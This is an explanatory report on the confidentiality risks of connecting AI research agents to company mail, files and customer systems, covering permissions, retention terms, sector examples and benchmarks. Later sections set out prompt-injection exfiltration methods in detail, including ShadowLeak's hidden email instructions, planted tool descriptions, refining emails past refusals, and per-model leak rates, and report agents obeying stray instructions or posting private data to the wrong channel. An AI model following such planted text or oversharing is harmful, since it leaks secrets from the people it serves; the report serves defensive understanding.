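# Enterprise risks of giving AI research agents confidential business and customer data

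## What a research agent does with company data

A research agent is an AI system that plans an investigation, searches and reads many sources by itself, and writes a report. OpenAI, Google and Perplexity each offer one called Deep Research, and Microsoft offers Researcher in its office assistant, Microsoft 365 Copilot. Early research agents worked mainly on the public web. Companies now also connect them to mailboxes, file stores, code and customer records, because a business question usually needs both internal and external information. The same agent therefore reads confidential documents, reads web pages that anyone could have written, and sends searches to outside services in a single run.

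### From question to report

*Security of Deep Research Agents* (Luo, Chen et al., 2026), a survey of the security literature, divides a research agent's work into planning, retrieval, evidence integration and report generation. *Researcher agent in Microsoft 365 Copilot* (Anand, 2025), from Microsoft's engineers, gives a hypothetical example that can be followed through all four stages, in which a user asks how "Product P" did in the fourth quarter compared with industry trends.

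The language model inside the agent can use the company's files only when their contents are in its context, a single text that the surrounding software assembles and adds to during the run. The first material comes from planning, when the agent may ask a clarifying question (which region, which competitor?) and then splits the task into finding the internal sales figures and finding outside reports on the quarter. Even at this stage, the context can hold more than the user typed. Researcher adds what Microsoft's index of people, projects and documents contains about the user. In another of Anand's examples, someone asks about "Olympus", and the system identifies an internal AI project on which that person's team plans to depend. In ChatGPT, according to OpenAI's *Deep research*, a guide for developers, an intermediate model rewrites the question and the user's clarifications as a longer,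 more detailed brief that states explicitly what the company wants to know.

Researcher then retrieves information in rounds. In the first, it pulls the quarterly sales report and finds that one feature, F, drove the growth. In the second, it fetches messages about F and searches the web for what competitors offer. Nobody had asked about F, but the agent learned of it from a confidential report and used it to choose its next searches. Researcher stops when another round would add almost nothing new. Luo and colleagues put the number of retrievals in one session at tens to hundreds, and Microsoft says a highly complex question takes 10 to 45 minutes.

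The search query leaves the company at this stage. Microsoft says Copilot sends its Bing search engine a query of a few words, without whole documents or anything that identifies the user or the company. Microsoft promises to treat the queries as confidential and not to train AI models on them. But the queries are not covered by its data protection addendum, the contract that governs its handling of customers' data, or by its commitments on American health-privacy law and on keeping European data in Europe. Microsoft's assurance to Researcher customers that all data stays inside the Microsoft 365 boundary therefore needs an exception for web searches. ChatGPT can also use information from a connected company system to write its web queries, according to OpenAI's *Connected apps in ChatGPT*.

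Between searches, the agent reviews its findings, removes duplicates, resolves conflicts and saves the results on what Anand calls a scratch pad. No data has to leave the company at this stage, but the notes mix internal and outside material, such as a figure from the sales report and a claim from an unknown author's web page. These notes influence the next round of searches. Luo and colleagues find that most systems rely on the model to judge which sources are credible.

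The agent then writes a report. In Microsoft's own evaluation of Researcher, on about 1,000 queries in early 2025, 61.5% of answers cited at least one company document, 55.4% an email, 33.8% a meeting transcript and 58.5% a web page. A report that combines such sources can be more sensitive than any one of them. ChatGPT users can download their reports as Word or PDF files, and anyone who receives the file can read it without having access to the emails it draws on.

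All four steps normally run on the provider's computers. This changes little for a company whose mail is already in Microsoft 365. Microsoft states that prompts, retrieved data and responses stay within that service, apart from web queries and add-ons. By contrast, a company that connects Google Drive to ChatGPT sends the contents of its files to a second provider. The choice of model can also change where data is processed. Microsoft excludes Anthropic's models, which customers can use in Researcher, from its commitment to process European data in Europe, and it turns them off by default for customers in the EU and the UK. OpenAI offers eligible business customers storage in ten countries or regions but guarantees local model processing only in the United States and Europe, so a Japanese firm can store its chats in Japan without a guarantee that the model runs there.

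### Connectors, tokens and inherited permissions

A connector lets an agent read a company system such as a mailbox, file store or customer database. (OpenAI now calls its connectors "apps".) Typically the user signs in to the system and approves a list of permissions. The system then issues an access token, which lets software act in the account without the password. The agent's software sends the token with each request and gets the data the user would get, within the approved permissions.

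An agent usually works in mailboxes and file stores under the identity of the person who starts it, so it can reach whatever that person can. Google and Microsoft both present this as a safeguard, and it does stop an employee from using the agent to open a colleague's private files. But it doesn't limit how much of the employee's own accessible data the agent can read. Security experts cited in *A viral TikTok about Copilot leaking layoffs is a joke* (John, 2026) say the problem is how much an employee turns out to have permission to see. People never open most of the files they have access to, but an agent may search those too. Microsoft's Researcher, for example, turns to archived mail when the main inbox holds too little information. One product manager in Microsoft's pilot was delighted that "it even found data in an archive I wouldn't have checked".

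ChatGPT's permission settings control when it asks before using its access to an app, but they do not narrow that access. Only disconnecting or disabling the app removes it. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, eligible apps are available to a research run automatically. So a mailbox connected in March to find one invoice can become a source for an unrelated market study in November, unless the user notices and excludes it.

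The company also does not always know that the connection exists. Heaton (2026) writes in *Your team's AI assistants are already signed in to work* that staff connect personal agents to work mail with one click, and that most Microsoft 365 set-ups do nothing to stop them. Heaton's firm sells technology advice, so "most" may be an overstatement, but the mechanism is the ordinary one described above.

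### Private files and web pages in one text

The model receives the user's request, the provider's standing instructions, the sales report, the emails and the web pages as one continuous text. It needs both sales figures and market information to compare a product's sales with the market. The model uses the whole text to produce its next step, which may be a search, a note or a sentence of the report.

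This text has no separate channel for commands. Providers mark where the user's words begin and end, and they train models to give those words priority. But the marks are part of the same input, and training makes a model likely to respect them but does not guarantee it. An agent may therefore follow an instruction it reads on a web page. Prompt injection exploits this by planting text that the agent obeys as if its user had written it. Such text can make the agent send data out of an organisation without permission, which is called exfiltration. OpenAI has several layers of defence and still tells developers that "no automated filter can catch every case".

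A research agent can start following instructions it finds in company data even when no attacker planted them. *How Deep Research Agents Can Leak Your Data*, a 2025 study of ChatGPT from Embrace The Red, reports that a researcher asked the agent for a table of open issues in a project tracker. One old ticket still held instructions from a test of a different product. ChatGPT read the ticket and apparently began looking for a way to post a message on Slack, the workplace chat service.

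Read-only access does not prevent leaks, because an agent's search queries go to whoever runs the search tool and can contain anything the agent has read. OpenAI relies on read-only access as a safeguard for deep research, which can read from connected systems but not change them. A custom data source must offer one function to search and another to fetch a document, and developers must turn off human approval of individual calls because OpenAI thinks reviewing read-only actions adds little. Embrace The Red connected ChatGPT to a project tracker and to an unrelated server that the researcher controlled. Encouraged by planted instructions, the agent put sensitive details from the tickets into its queries to that server. The study concludes that every tool in a run sits inside the same trust boundary.

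### The five trust boundaries

A trust boundary is a line across which material or control passes between parties who have no particular reason to trust each other. Luo and colleagues mark five around a research agent:

1. Between the user and the agent. The person asking may be the attacker.
2. Between the agent and the web. Anyone can publish a page, and third parties decide how high it ranks. This is the widest boundary and the one researchers have studied most.
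3. Between the agent and those who carry or watch its searches. An advertiser, a search supplier or a compromised relay can insert results or replace them. Search suppliers and people watching the network can see the queries.
4. Between what the agent has read and what it does next. One round's reading steers the next round's searches. Where several agents share a job, this boundary also covers the tasks and memory that pass between them.
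5. Between the report and its readers, whether people or other software, who take it as a conclusion and act on it.

For company data, the second and fourth boundaries explain how an outsider can steer the agent, and the third and fifth are where secrets can leak. The scheme has no boundary between the agent and the company's own mailbox or file store. Luo and colleagues built it around the open web, although they count private documents among an agent's sources and leaking them among its failures. A password does not make a mailbox safe, because anyone who knows the address can put text into it. ShadowLeak, a 2025 attack on ChatGPT's deep research, began with an email. The survey also leaves a gap around the tools' suppliers, as none of the 34 studies it coded examines an attacker who controls a search service or a tool server.

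### Consumer and business accounts

A run also leaves copies of the data with the AI provider. The kind of account mostly determines how long the provider keeps them (retention, which includes logs and backups) and whether it may train models on them. The table gives the 2026 terms for OpenAI and Google, the two providers whose consumer and business terms differ most. The sources are OpenAI's consumer terms, *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT* and *Business data privacy, security, and compliance*, and Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* and notice for business customers.

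| Account | Use in training | Retention |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Free, Go, Plus, Pro | Allowed, including content from connected apps, if the user's model-improvement setting is on | Until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days |
| ChatGPT Business, Enterprise, Edu; developer access | Not by default | Enterprise and Edu customers set the period; qualifying developer customers can choose zero |
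| Gemini, personal account | Allowed while the "Keep Activity" setting is on; human reviewers read some chats | 18 months by default; up to three years for reviewed chats, even if the user deletes them |
| Gemini app, business account | Not without the customer's permission | Up to 36 months, as administrators decide |

Anthropic's consumer terms resemble OpenAI's. *How long do you store my data?* allows Anthropic to keep de-identified chats in its training systems for up to five years if the user agrees to training. For business customers, under *How long do you store my organization's data?*, Anthropic automatically deletes data sent through its API within 30 days but keeps saved chats until the customer deletes them. Anthropic may keep a consumer or business chat for up to two years if its automated systems flag it as breaking the rules. Microsoft promises not to train foundation models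 on Copilot prompts, responses or the company data Copilot retrieves.

Stated retention periods have important exceptions. At OpenAI, deleting a chat does not delete files the user has saved separately, and deleted files may remain in backups for another 30 days. Since 9 June 2026, under its *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, Anthropic has required 30 days' retention for its most capable models, even for customers who otherwise have zero-retention arrangements. Anthropic says it does this because some misuse becomes visible only across many requests. Its staff cannot read the retained text by default, and a small group of reviewers can do so only through a logged procedure.

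These terms depend on the account with the AI provider, regardless of who owns the data. If an employee connects a work mailbox to a personal ChatGPT account, consumer terms apply to the company's mail. OpenAI lets Enterprise customers block new connections of this kind for some apps, but the block does not cut off existing connections.

### How confidentiality fails

The terms of a business account determine what the provider may do with the text, but they do not control what the agent sends out or writes down while it works. An outsider can exploit those actions by taking control of the agent, for example through prompt injection. An outsider can also steal the access token behind a connector and open the connected account without involving the agent. Either way, the outsider can reach much of what the employee could open.

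Someone who can see an agent's searches can also infer a secret from them. In Microsoft's example of Copilot's web search, an employee writes that the company is considering acquiring Fabrikam, a fictional firm. Copilot sends Bing two queries, "Fabrikam strategy" and "Fabrikam financials". Neither mentions an acquisition, and two queries are weak evidence of one. But a research agent may send a hundred queries on the same subject in one run, and together these could reveal the company's interest.

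Finally, an agent can read or disclose too much even when nobody is attacking or watching it. Heaton describes how Shane Mac, the chief executive of a software company, set up an agent to report on his personal bank accounts. Mac gave it read-only access and told it to report only to him, in a chat named "My Personal Exec Team". It instead posted his balance, savings and biggest expenses to the company's "Exec-team" channel on Slack. Mac had connected Slack to a different agent, but all of his agents shared the same connections.

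## What agents can reach in finance, science, policy and engineering

When OpenAI launched deep research on 2 February 2025, it said the agent was for "intensive knowledge work in areas like finance, science, policy, and engineering". According to OpenAI's *Introducing deep research* (2025), the agent could then read only the open web and files the user uploaded, with access to internal sources to come later. On 10 February 2026, OpenAI let users connect it to any app, or to any server that uses the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a common standard for linking AI agents to other software. A bank analyst who used the agent in early 2025 to read published annual reports can now also use it to read the bank's own deal files, if someone connects them.

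### Finance

A banker looking for business might ask an agent which clients may want to buy a particular company and how much they could afford to pay. The agent would need the bank's client database, its valuation models and its correspondence with those clients. If a sale has already begun, it would also need the data room, an online folder where the seller shares confidential documents with bidders. These files contain the names of companies that are secretly for sale, the most a buyer will pay, and the shares and debts that clients hold.

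Anthropic sells agents for financial work, and its *Agents for financial services* lists ten ready-made ones. One lists takeover targets and drafts pitchbooks, the slide decks bankers use to win business. Another checks valuations, and a third assembles "know your customer" files, the identity and ownership papers that a bank must collect on its clients. The agents' connectors reach a firm's data warehouses, research archives and client databases, and a newer connector searches data rooms hosted by SS&C Intralinks. An add-on described in Anthropic's *Advancing Claude for Financial Services* turns data room documents into spreadsheets of financial information, customer lists and contract terms. A firm can run the agents alongside an analyst or let them work alone, on a nightly schedule or across all its deals.

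Some banks already use agents in this way. Deutsche Bank (2026) helped Google Cloud design its Financial Research Agent, which combines market information with company data and writes client briefings and financial analyses. The bank's first users serve medium-sized German companies. Many such companies are family-owned and publish little, so their bank may hold the fullest account of their finances outside the company. Deutsche Bank says the agent works within existing permissions and keeps an audit log, though the bank is describing a product it helped design. InvestmentNews' *Wall Street banks promoting AI agents from research aids into digital coworkers* quotes Richard James, UBS's head of AI product, as saying that agents there "gather all internal information from meetings, accounts and e-mail communications". The article also reports that the agents produce thousands of alerts a day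 for financial advisers, for example when a client's annuity is about to mature.

A trader who learned of a takeover before its announcement could buy the target's shares cheaply. A rival bidder or the seller would want to know the buyer's maximum price. If a fund has to sell a large holding quickly, anyone who knows this can sell first and leave the fund with a worse price. A bank's compliance files would also be useful to outsiders. In *Emerging Trend in GenAI* (Ruppert), an official of FINRA, the body that oversees US brokers, includes agents that monitor trading for signs of insider dealing among the types that firms are beginning to explore. Such an agent would hold information about whom the firm suspects, which the suspects would want.

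Large banks also have to keep some departments' secrets from others. For example, one department may be advising on a takeover while another trades the companies' shares. Bankers call the rules, permissions and separate systems between such departments an information barrier. US law requires brokers and investment advisers to have policies reasonably designed to prevent the misuse of inside information (unpublished information that would move the price of a security), even if nobody trades on that information.

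An agent can undermine the information barrier by storing files from several live deals in one knowledge base. *When AI Models Access Nonpublic Information* (2026), by Michael, Griswold and colleagues at Skadden, a law firm that advises clients on such risks, calls this "cross-deal contamination". Suppose one team at a bank is advising on a secret bid for a chipmaker, and a second team has a client that sells equipment to the same chipmaker. The second team asks the agent how secure those sales are. If the agent searches both teams' files, its answer may mention the bid, or may just suggest with unexplained confidence that the chipmaker is about to change hands. Michael and colleagues add that a bank can keep a model's data on the correct side of the barrier and still expose it by letting staff on the other side query the model. An agent that works across all of a bank's deals can therefore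 cause contamination unless the bank separates its access by deal.

Inconvenience was part of the old barrier between teams at investment banks. Research, advisory and client teams often use separate systems, and a banker who wants data from another team's system has to ask someone who knows how to get it. The London Stock Exchange Group (LSEG), which sells financial data, thinks AI could lower those barriers and presents this as a benefit, though it expects regulation to preserve some formal separation. It probably is a benefit for most data. But an agent with a valid permission normally won't ask why the banker wants the data, as a colleague could.

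### Science

A drug company might ask an agent which of three experimental compounds to take into human trials. The agent would compare the company's own laboratory results with published papers and what competitors have registered. Much of the company's data may be in Benchling, a system biotech companies use for their laboratory records. Benchling (2025) announced that its agents, working inside Anthropic's Claude, search molecules and assay results (measurements of how a substance behaves in a test), pull context "buried in lab notebooks" and give scientists "decision-ready reports in minutes".

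For later stages of drug development, Anthropic has added a connector to Medidata, whose software companies use to run clinical trials. The connector lets Claude read how quickly past trials enrolled patients and how well each trial site performed. Anthropic also offers Claude for drafting trial protocols from a company's own templates and data, finding gaps in regulatory documents and answering regulators' questions. In a related product for hospitals and insurers, Claude checks patients' records against the criteria for covering a treatment. Other connectors give Claude access to public sources such as PubMed, a database of biomedical papers, and the US register of clinical trials.

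Large companies are adopting these tools. Jensen (2026), in *Novo looks to Anthropic’s AI models to ‘supercharge’ drug development*, reported that the Danish drugmaker Novo Nordisk will use Anthropic's Claude Science. According to Anthropic's *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026), the company's scientists have worked for several months with six organisations that develop medicines, including Bristol Myers Squibb. Anthropic has also begun its own drug discovery, with programmes for rare childhood forms of muscular dystrophy. A drugmaker that connects its notebooks to Claude is therefore sending them to a company with its own drug programmes, and it depends on its contract and Anthropic's internal controls to keep its data separate from those programmes. There is no sign that Anthropic has misused customers' data, but a drugmaker would normally ask any other supplier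 with its own pipeline how it maintains that separation.

A competitor can learn from the failures in a laboratory notebook as well as the successes. If a company has spent two years showing that a compound damages the liver, a rival who reads the notebook can skip that work. Trial results are worth most to investors, because one result can double a small company's share price or wipe out most of it. Draft patents show what a company is about to claim, so a rival can steer its research around the claims or hurry to publish something that weakens them. Scientists and patent lawyers usually draft these together over email, so an agent with access to a scientist's mailbox may find a draft even if the company never connected the agent to its patent files.

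### Policy

An official preparing for trade talks might ask an agent to compare the other side's published demands with their own government's position. The demands are on the web, but the government's position is spread across a shared drive and several mailboxes, in a negotiating mandate, drafts of the treaty text, legal advice and notes of calls with ministers. The most sensitive detail is usually the fallback, the worst terms the government would still accept. If the other side learns the fallback, it has little reason to offer anything better.

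Draft rules are valuable mainly before publication, when a company that sees one can lobby against it early, change its products before competitors do, or trade on its expected effect. Someone who reports wrongdoing to a regulator risks their employer finding out, even if the report doesn't name them. If it mentions a fault on one machine during one week's night shift, the factory manager may know at once who was there.

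There is less public evidence about agents in policy work than in finance or science. The clearest deployment is at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which announced agentic AI for all its employees, according to BioSpace's *As FDA Deploys Agentic AI, Pharma Begins Testing the Next Frontier*. FDA staff review unpublished trial data and manufacturing details that companies must submit to get a product approved, so the agency holds the secrets of direct competitors. How much of this material an agent can open depends on the FDA's own permissions.

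Companies also do policy work when they decide how to respond to a rule. In one task from *DRBench* (2025), a set of tests for research agents, a user asks how an invented carmaker, Elexion Automotive, can balance battery warranties against new emissions rules while "staying on track with our production timelines through 2035". The rules are public, but the agent needs the production timelines to answer. *MosaicLeaks* (Gurung, Gella and colleagues, 2026) lists facts in the DRBench files that each company would want to keep private, including that Elexion has committed 40% of its production timeline to those rules. A question about regulation has therefore led the agent to production plans, which would interest a competitor more than Elexion's views on the law.

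### Engineering

An engineering manager might ask which promised features a team has not built yet, and why. Most of the answer is in the code repository, where pull requests (proposed changes to the code) show what the team has built. The reasons are more likely to be in chat messages and meeting transcripts.

*SlackBench* (2026) reproduces this arrangement with real code repositories. Its tests give current coding agents, including Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, seven tools for Slack and 14 read-only tools for GitHub that cover repositories, code, issues and pull requests. One question is about the tasks a colleague named Ryan still has to do. In another, a user writing a recommendation letter for Marcus's PhD application wants a summary of his research contributions. An agent that can read a project's messages and code can also assemble, in minutes, a record of how well each person worked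 on it.

Employees outside engineering also use coding agents. Walleye Capital, a hedge fund of about 400 people, says that every employee uses Claude Code, including those in traditionally nontechnical jobs. This claim comes from a customer testimonial on Anthropic's finance page, but it shows that a company's code and trading data can end up within reach of the same tool.

A competitor would gain from source code, product designs and the list of features that a company has discussed but not announced. Criminals have more use for unresolved bugs, since some of them are ways to break in, and they would value credentials even more. Programs need passwords and keys to reach databases and other services, and developers sometimes leave these in configuration files next to the code. An agent working out how a program connects to the customer database will probably open one of those files. Unlike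 a stolen design, a stolen database password also opens a second system that nobody had connected to the agent. Anthropic offers a vault for the keys its hosted agents use, but the vault doesn't remove passwords that developers have left in the code.

The law also limits who may see some engineering files, and where. Governments control the export of technical data on weapons, many aerospace parts and some advanced chips. In the United States, sending controlled data to a server abroad or showing it to a foreign national can count as an export that needs a licence. Foreign governments and their arms makers have the most to gain from such data, but an engineer may break the rules just by connecting a folder of drawings to an agent that runs in a country where the data isn't allowed.

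### What the benchmarks put in front of agents

Companies rarely publish what their agents open, so benchmarks give the most detailed view of the material in a typical run. DRBench comes from researchers at ServiceNow and HERB from Salesforce, and both companies sell AI agents to businesses. Both benchmarks measure how well an agent answers, but they don't penalize it for opening files it did not need.

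*DRBench* contains 100 tasks for three invented companies: Lee's Market (a supermarket chain), MediConn Solutions (an online healthcare company) and Elexion. Language models wrote the companies' files, and people checked them. Each task spreads its files across typically two to four applications, drawn from shared storage, workplace chat, email and a simulated laptop. In one task, an employee asks how Lee's Market can use an American food-tracing rule to improve safety and customer trust. A good answer has to mention that the company tracks 250 high-risk products, that it cut food waste by 8% in one quarter and saved $1.2 million, and that 85% of its high-risk suppliers comply with the rule. The supplier figure is in an email in the employee's Sent folder, and the food-waste figure is in a PDF on food safety.

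Most of the files in a DRBench task are irrelevant. The hardest Lee's Market task on customer service has 16 facts that belong in the answer and 33 documents that contain none of them, and other tasks have roughly the same ratio. An agent usually has to read at least part of a document to find out that it is irrelevant. In the 2025 tests, agents kept over 90% of the planted distractions out of their reports. That is good for the report's reader, but it does not measure how many of those documents entered the agent's context. The number that entered matters more for confidentiality, because an agent can send out anything in its context.

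HERB is larger and covers a single software company, also invented. *Benchmarking Deep Search over Heterogeneous Enterprise Data* (Choubey, Peng and colleagues, 2025) describes a simulation of 530 employees working on 30 products. The agent can search 39,190 items, of which 33,632 are Slack messages. The rest include 3,562 pull requests, 400 documents, 321 meeting transcripts and 120 customer profiles. One question is which customer has the most unresolved bugs in a given product. No document contains the answer, so the agent has to list the bugs that no pull request has fixed, find the Slack discussion or meeting that links each one to a customer, and count them. The answer would be useful to a competitor's sales team because it identifies the customer with the most reason to leave.

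Agents did poorly on both benchmarks in 2025. The best agent in HERB averaged about 33 out of 100. In DRBench, OpenAI's Deep Research found 42% of the facts it should have found, even when it received the files directly and did not have to search the company's applications for them. Choubey and colleagues blamed search more than reasoning, because Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash averaged about 77 when they gave it all the material on a product at once. Current models probably do better on both benchmarks. Each improvement makes an agent more useful but also better at finding secrets, because both depend on the same skill that the benchmarks reward.

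Real companies hold more dangerous material than either benchmark contains. DRBench's ten subject areas include sales, compliance, marketing and cybersecurity, but none is devoted to law, corporate finance or personnel. Gurung and colleagues listed as private such facts as MediConn's spending on training in one quarter ($300,000) and the number of job applications Lee's Market received in another (500). A company would rather not publish these figures, but their disclosure would not threaten its survival. The environments are also small. Each DRBench task comes with a few dozen documents at most, whereas a real manager's account may give access to ten years of email.

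### How much more staff accounts can open than their jobs need

An agent that inherits a person's permissions also inherits any access that person should not have had. Such access builds up, for example, when people change jobs and keep their old permissions, or when someone shares a folder with the whole company because that is quicker than listing the people who need it.

The evidence on the scale of this problem is weak. The security experts John quoted on broad permissions were giving an opinion, not a measurement. IBISWorld's *How Intelligence Is Built into Banking Workflows* reports that front-line staff at one Australian bank had access to more than 100 tools by their own count. IBISWorld sells industry data that banks can build into such tools, and it told the story to argue for having fewer places to look. The count shows how wide a bank employee's access can be, but not how much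 of that access was excessive, because a banker may need a hundred tools over a year.

To measure excess access properly, a company would have to compare the files each account can open with the files its holder needed over a year or so. It is hard to tell which files someone needed, because logs record only what people opened, and someone may have a good reason to keep access to a file they haven't opened yet, such as an emergency plan. Michael and colleagues suggest that financial firms ask a simpler question before they let an AI tool near nonpublic information. They should ask which sources the tool can access at all, which implies that some firms may not know.

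BNY, an American bank, uses what it calls digital employees, each with specific tasks and its own login, according to InvestmentNews. Separate logins let the bank apply least privilege, which means giving a person or program only the access its task needs. An agent that prepares payment reports can then have access to the payment system alone, even if its human manager can open other systems. But a separate login doesn't guarantee limited access. If the bank gives the agent broad access to save time, the agent can still reach data its task doesn't need.

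### An invented example: whether to buy a supplier

Suppose a company makes insulin pumps and is considering buying the firm that supplies their pressure sensors. The head of acquisitions asks an agent whether to go ahead. The agent searches everything it can open through that person's account and finds five relevant documents. These include patient complaints, which the agent can open only because someone once shared that folder with all managers.

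| Document | What it contains | Who normally reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Board paper | Approval to pay up to €60 million, and a wish to sign by June | Directors and a few executives |
| Valuation | An estimate that the supplier is worth €52 million if its products have no serious fault | Finance staff |
| Test results | Evidence that sensors from batch 7 misread when warm, and a list of the pumps that contain them, which are 8% of those sold | Engineers |
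| Patient complaints | 14 reports of wrong doses, with names, symptoms and pump serial numbers | Complaints staff |
| Lawyer's memo | Advice that the supplier must pay for any recall its parts cause, and that after a purchase the buyer would bear that cost | The legal department and senior executives |

The agent compares the serial numbers in the complaints with the list of pumps in the test results. Eleven of the 14 complaints concern pumps with batch 7 sensors. If the sensors were unrelated to the complaints, the expected number would be about one, since 8% of 14 is 1.1. The agent concludes that the sensors probably caused the wrong doses and that a recall is likely. It estimates from news reports of similar recalls that this would cost €12 million, and it finds in the lawyer's memo who would pay. It subtracts the €12 million from the valuation and advises an opening bid of €40 million,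 while noting that the board will go to €60 million and wants to finish by June.

Before the agent ran, nobody in the company knew that the sensors were probably harming patients. The engineers knew about a laboratory fault, and the complaints staff knew about 14 unhappy patients. This is the mosaic effect, in which pieces of information that look harmless separately reveal a secret when combined, although some of these pieces were far from harmless on their own. The agent found the connection by matching records across systems. This is an ordinary skill, which HERB tests with its question about customers and bugs, and it is the reason for connecting the systems.

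The report would also save a thief a lot of work because it gives the conclusion in two pages. Without it, the thief would have to find the five documents among thousands of others, notice that the serial numbers matched, and understand what the contract meant for the price. The supplier's owners could use the report to hold out for €60 million. A trader could sell the pump maker's shares before any recall, and a lawyer for an injured patient could decide whom to sue and over which batch.

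The agent's report does not need patient names, so a leak of the report could do the patients less harm than a leak of the complaints file. How much less depends on what the report includes, and the agent may well quote a complaint or two to support its conclusion.

The conclusion might also be wrong. If most of the batch 7 pumps went to one hospital that reports every small problem, the sensors might not be at fault. A leak of the report would still be dangerous, because patients and investors who read that the pumps give wrong doses would react long before anyone had checked how the hospital reports problems.

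Each of the five documents had its own set of readers, and the law treats each document differently. The report combines all five but has none of their restrictions unless someone adds them. To respect the original limits, the company would have to show the report only to people allowed to read all five sources, possibly only two or three executives. If the head of acquisitions saves it in the deal team's shared folder, everyone on the team can read the board's maximum price and the lawyer's advice, and so can any agent a team member later runs.

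## How an outsider takes over an agent or its access

An outsider who wants the pump maker's report or its source documents can hijack the agent through prompt injection or steal the access token for one of its connectors. Researchers have demonstrated prompt injection against products from Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, and thieves have used stolen tokens to take data from real companies.

### ShadowLeak

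In 2025, three researchers at the security firm Radware got ChatGPT's deep research to send personal details from a Gmail inbox to a server they controlled. Radware describes the attack in *ShadowLeak*, a page that also advertises the firm's protection for AI agents. OpenAI confirmed receiving the report through its bug bounty programme, according to The Record's *OpenAI fixes zero-click ShadowLeak vulnerability affecting ChatGPT Deep Research agent*.

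The attacker emails someone who has connected Gmail to ChatGPT. The email looks like a routine message about a company restructuring, but it also contains instructions for an AI agent, which the sender can format so that a person doesn't notice them. The instructions take effect only when the recipient asks ChatGPT to research their inbox, and the recipient doesn't have to open the email. In Radware's test, the user asked for everything in that day's emails about the process for a new employee.

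The agent then reads the day's mail, which includes a genuine message from human resources with an employee's name and address, and a message from the attacker. Both end up in the agent's context, and it follows the attacker's instructions as if the user had written them. It requests a web page from the attacker's server and includes the name and address in the request. The server can record the request, so the attacker has the data even if the page is empty. The agent does not ask the user to confirm any of this and goes on to write its report.

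At first, ChatGPT identified the researchers' direct instructions as malicious and refused to follow them. Later it sometimes requested the page but left out the personal details. The researchers kept adjusting the email, partly by reading the reasoning ChatGPT displayed as it worked. Radware says the final version succeeded in 100% of repeated tests, but doesn't say how many it ran. The figure covers one carefully refined email and one arrangement of mailbox and browser, so a company can't use it to estimate how likely an average malicious email is to work. But an attacker can refine an email in the same way, on their own account, before sending it to anyone.

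The data left from OpenAI's servers, so it did not pass through the company's own network or laptops, where companies normally look for leaks. In earlier attacks on AI assistants, the victim's browser sent the data, which gave the company's security tools a chance to block it. Radware also found no restriction on which addresses the agent could open, although OpenAI did restrict the sites from which ChatGPT could display images.

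Radware says the user had no visible sign of the leak either. ChatGPT does have a side panel that lists the tools an agent uses and the data it sends them, and Embrace The Red found that the panel gave a rough idea of what the agent was doing. It isn't clear whether the panel would have revealed ShadowLeak, and few people would watch it for a whole run.

Radware reported the flaw on 18 June 2025 and sent a more reliable version of the attack the next day. OpenAI fixed it in early August without telling the researchers, and marked it as resolved on 3 September. The flaw stayed open for at least six weeks after the report. Radware told The Record that it had not seen anyone exploit it.

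Radware demonstrated the attack only through Gmail, but argues that it would work through any connector that feeds text to the agent, including shared files, calendar invitations, customer databases and the issue lists of code repositories. The argument is sound because the agent reads text from all of them in the same way. Strangers can write to more of these systems than a company might expect. For example, someone who fills in a contact form on a company's website may be writing directly into its customer database.

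### From one connector to another

ShadowLeak got data out through the agent's web browser. An agent with several connectors can also leak data through the queries it sends to them. In Embrace The Red's test, ChatGPT passed details from a project tracker to an unrelated server this way.

In that test, the agent took the name of a live service and its credentials from several tickets and put them together in a single query. A password is of limited use to someone who doesn't know what it opens, so the combined query was more useful to a thief than any single ticket.

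In another version of the test, the researcher planted the instructions in the outside server's description of its tool, which an agent reads to learn what the tool is for, instead of in the company's data. ChatGPT followed them and began writing its queries in the voice of a caveman. The instructions were a joke, but a dishonest supplier could use the same method to ask for something valuable. The supplier wouldn't have to get an email into anyone's inbox, because the company would already have connected the supplier's tool.

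Data can pass between connectors without an attacker. If a user asks how the complaints in a mailbox compare with the records in an outside service, the agent has to include information from the mailbox in its query. Embrace The Red found that details ChatGPT had stored about the user from earlier conversations could also reach the connected tools, and that its web searches went to the shopping platform Shopify as well as to Bing.

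A company can't judge whether a connector is safe without considering the agent's other tools. Suppose an analyst connects a mailbox to an agent, uses it safely for months, and then adds a free tool that looks up shipping prices. The tool's maker may now receive text from the mailbox, even though nobody has changed the mailbox's settings.

### How often one web page succeeds

A research agent reads far more web pages than emails from strangers. Rall, Bauer and colleagues (2025), in *Exploiting Web Search Tools of AI Agents for Data Exfiltration*, measured how often a single page could make an agent leak an internal secret. They built an agent with one tool to fetch web pages and another to search an invented company's knowledge base, which contained a secret about "Project Alpha".

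The user asked the agent to summarise a blog post. The post contained part of Wikipedia's article on artificial intelligence and instructions, invisible to human readers, to look up the secret and send it to the researchers' server. The agent could send the secret only by fetching another page, using the same tool that had brought in the instructions.

The researchers wrote the instructions in 89 ways and gave each of them 12 forms, which included the plain original, rewordings, a Hindi translation and disguises. They ran each of the resulting 1,068 attempts once on each model.

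| Developer | Share of attempts in which the model sent out the secret |
|---|---|
| xAI | Grok 4: 72.4%; Grok Code Fast 1: 8.2%; Grok 3 Mini: 4.5% |
| Inception | Mercury: 29.1% |
| Alibaba | Qwen3 235B: 28.3%; Qwen3 32B: 8.2%; Qwen 2.5 72B: 5.2% |
| Meta | Llama 4 Scout: 14.8%; Llama 4 Maverick: 10.1%; Llama 3.3 70B: 5.0% |
| Anthropic | Claude 3 Haiku: 6.0%; Claude Sonnet 4: 0.0% |
| Nous Research | Hermes 4 70B: 6.0%; Hermes 4 405B: 0.1% |
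| Z.ai | GLM-4 32B: 4.2% |
| DeepSeek | V3.1: 1.9%; V3 (March 2025 version): 1.4% |
| Google | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite: 1.4%; Gemini 1.5 Flash 8B: 0.3%; Gemini 2.0 Flash: 0.2%; Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite: 0.0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-4.1 nano: 1.2%; gpt-oss-20b: 1.0%; gpt-oss-120b: 0.0%; GPT-5 nano: 0.0% |
| Mistral | Small 3.2: 0.7% |
| Amazon | Nova Micro: 0.0%; Nova Lite: 0.0% |

Grok 4 leaked the secret about 770 times, and Hermes 4 405B about once. Model size doesn't explain such differences. The Hermes model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training) leaked far more often than the one with 405 billion, but Llama 4 Maverick, with 402 billion, leaked twice as often as Llama 3.3, with 70 billion.

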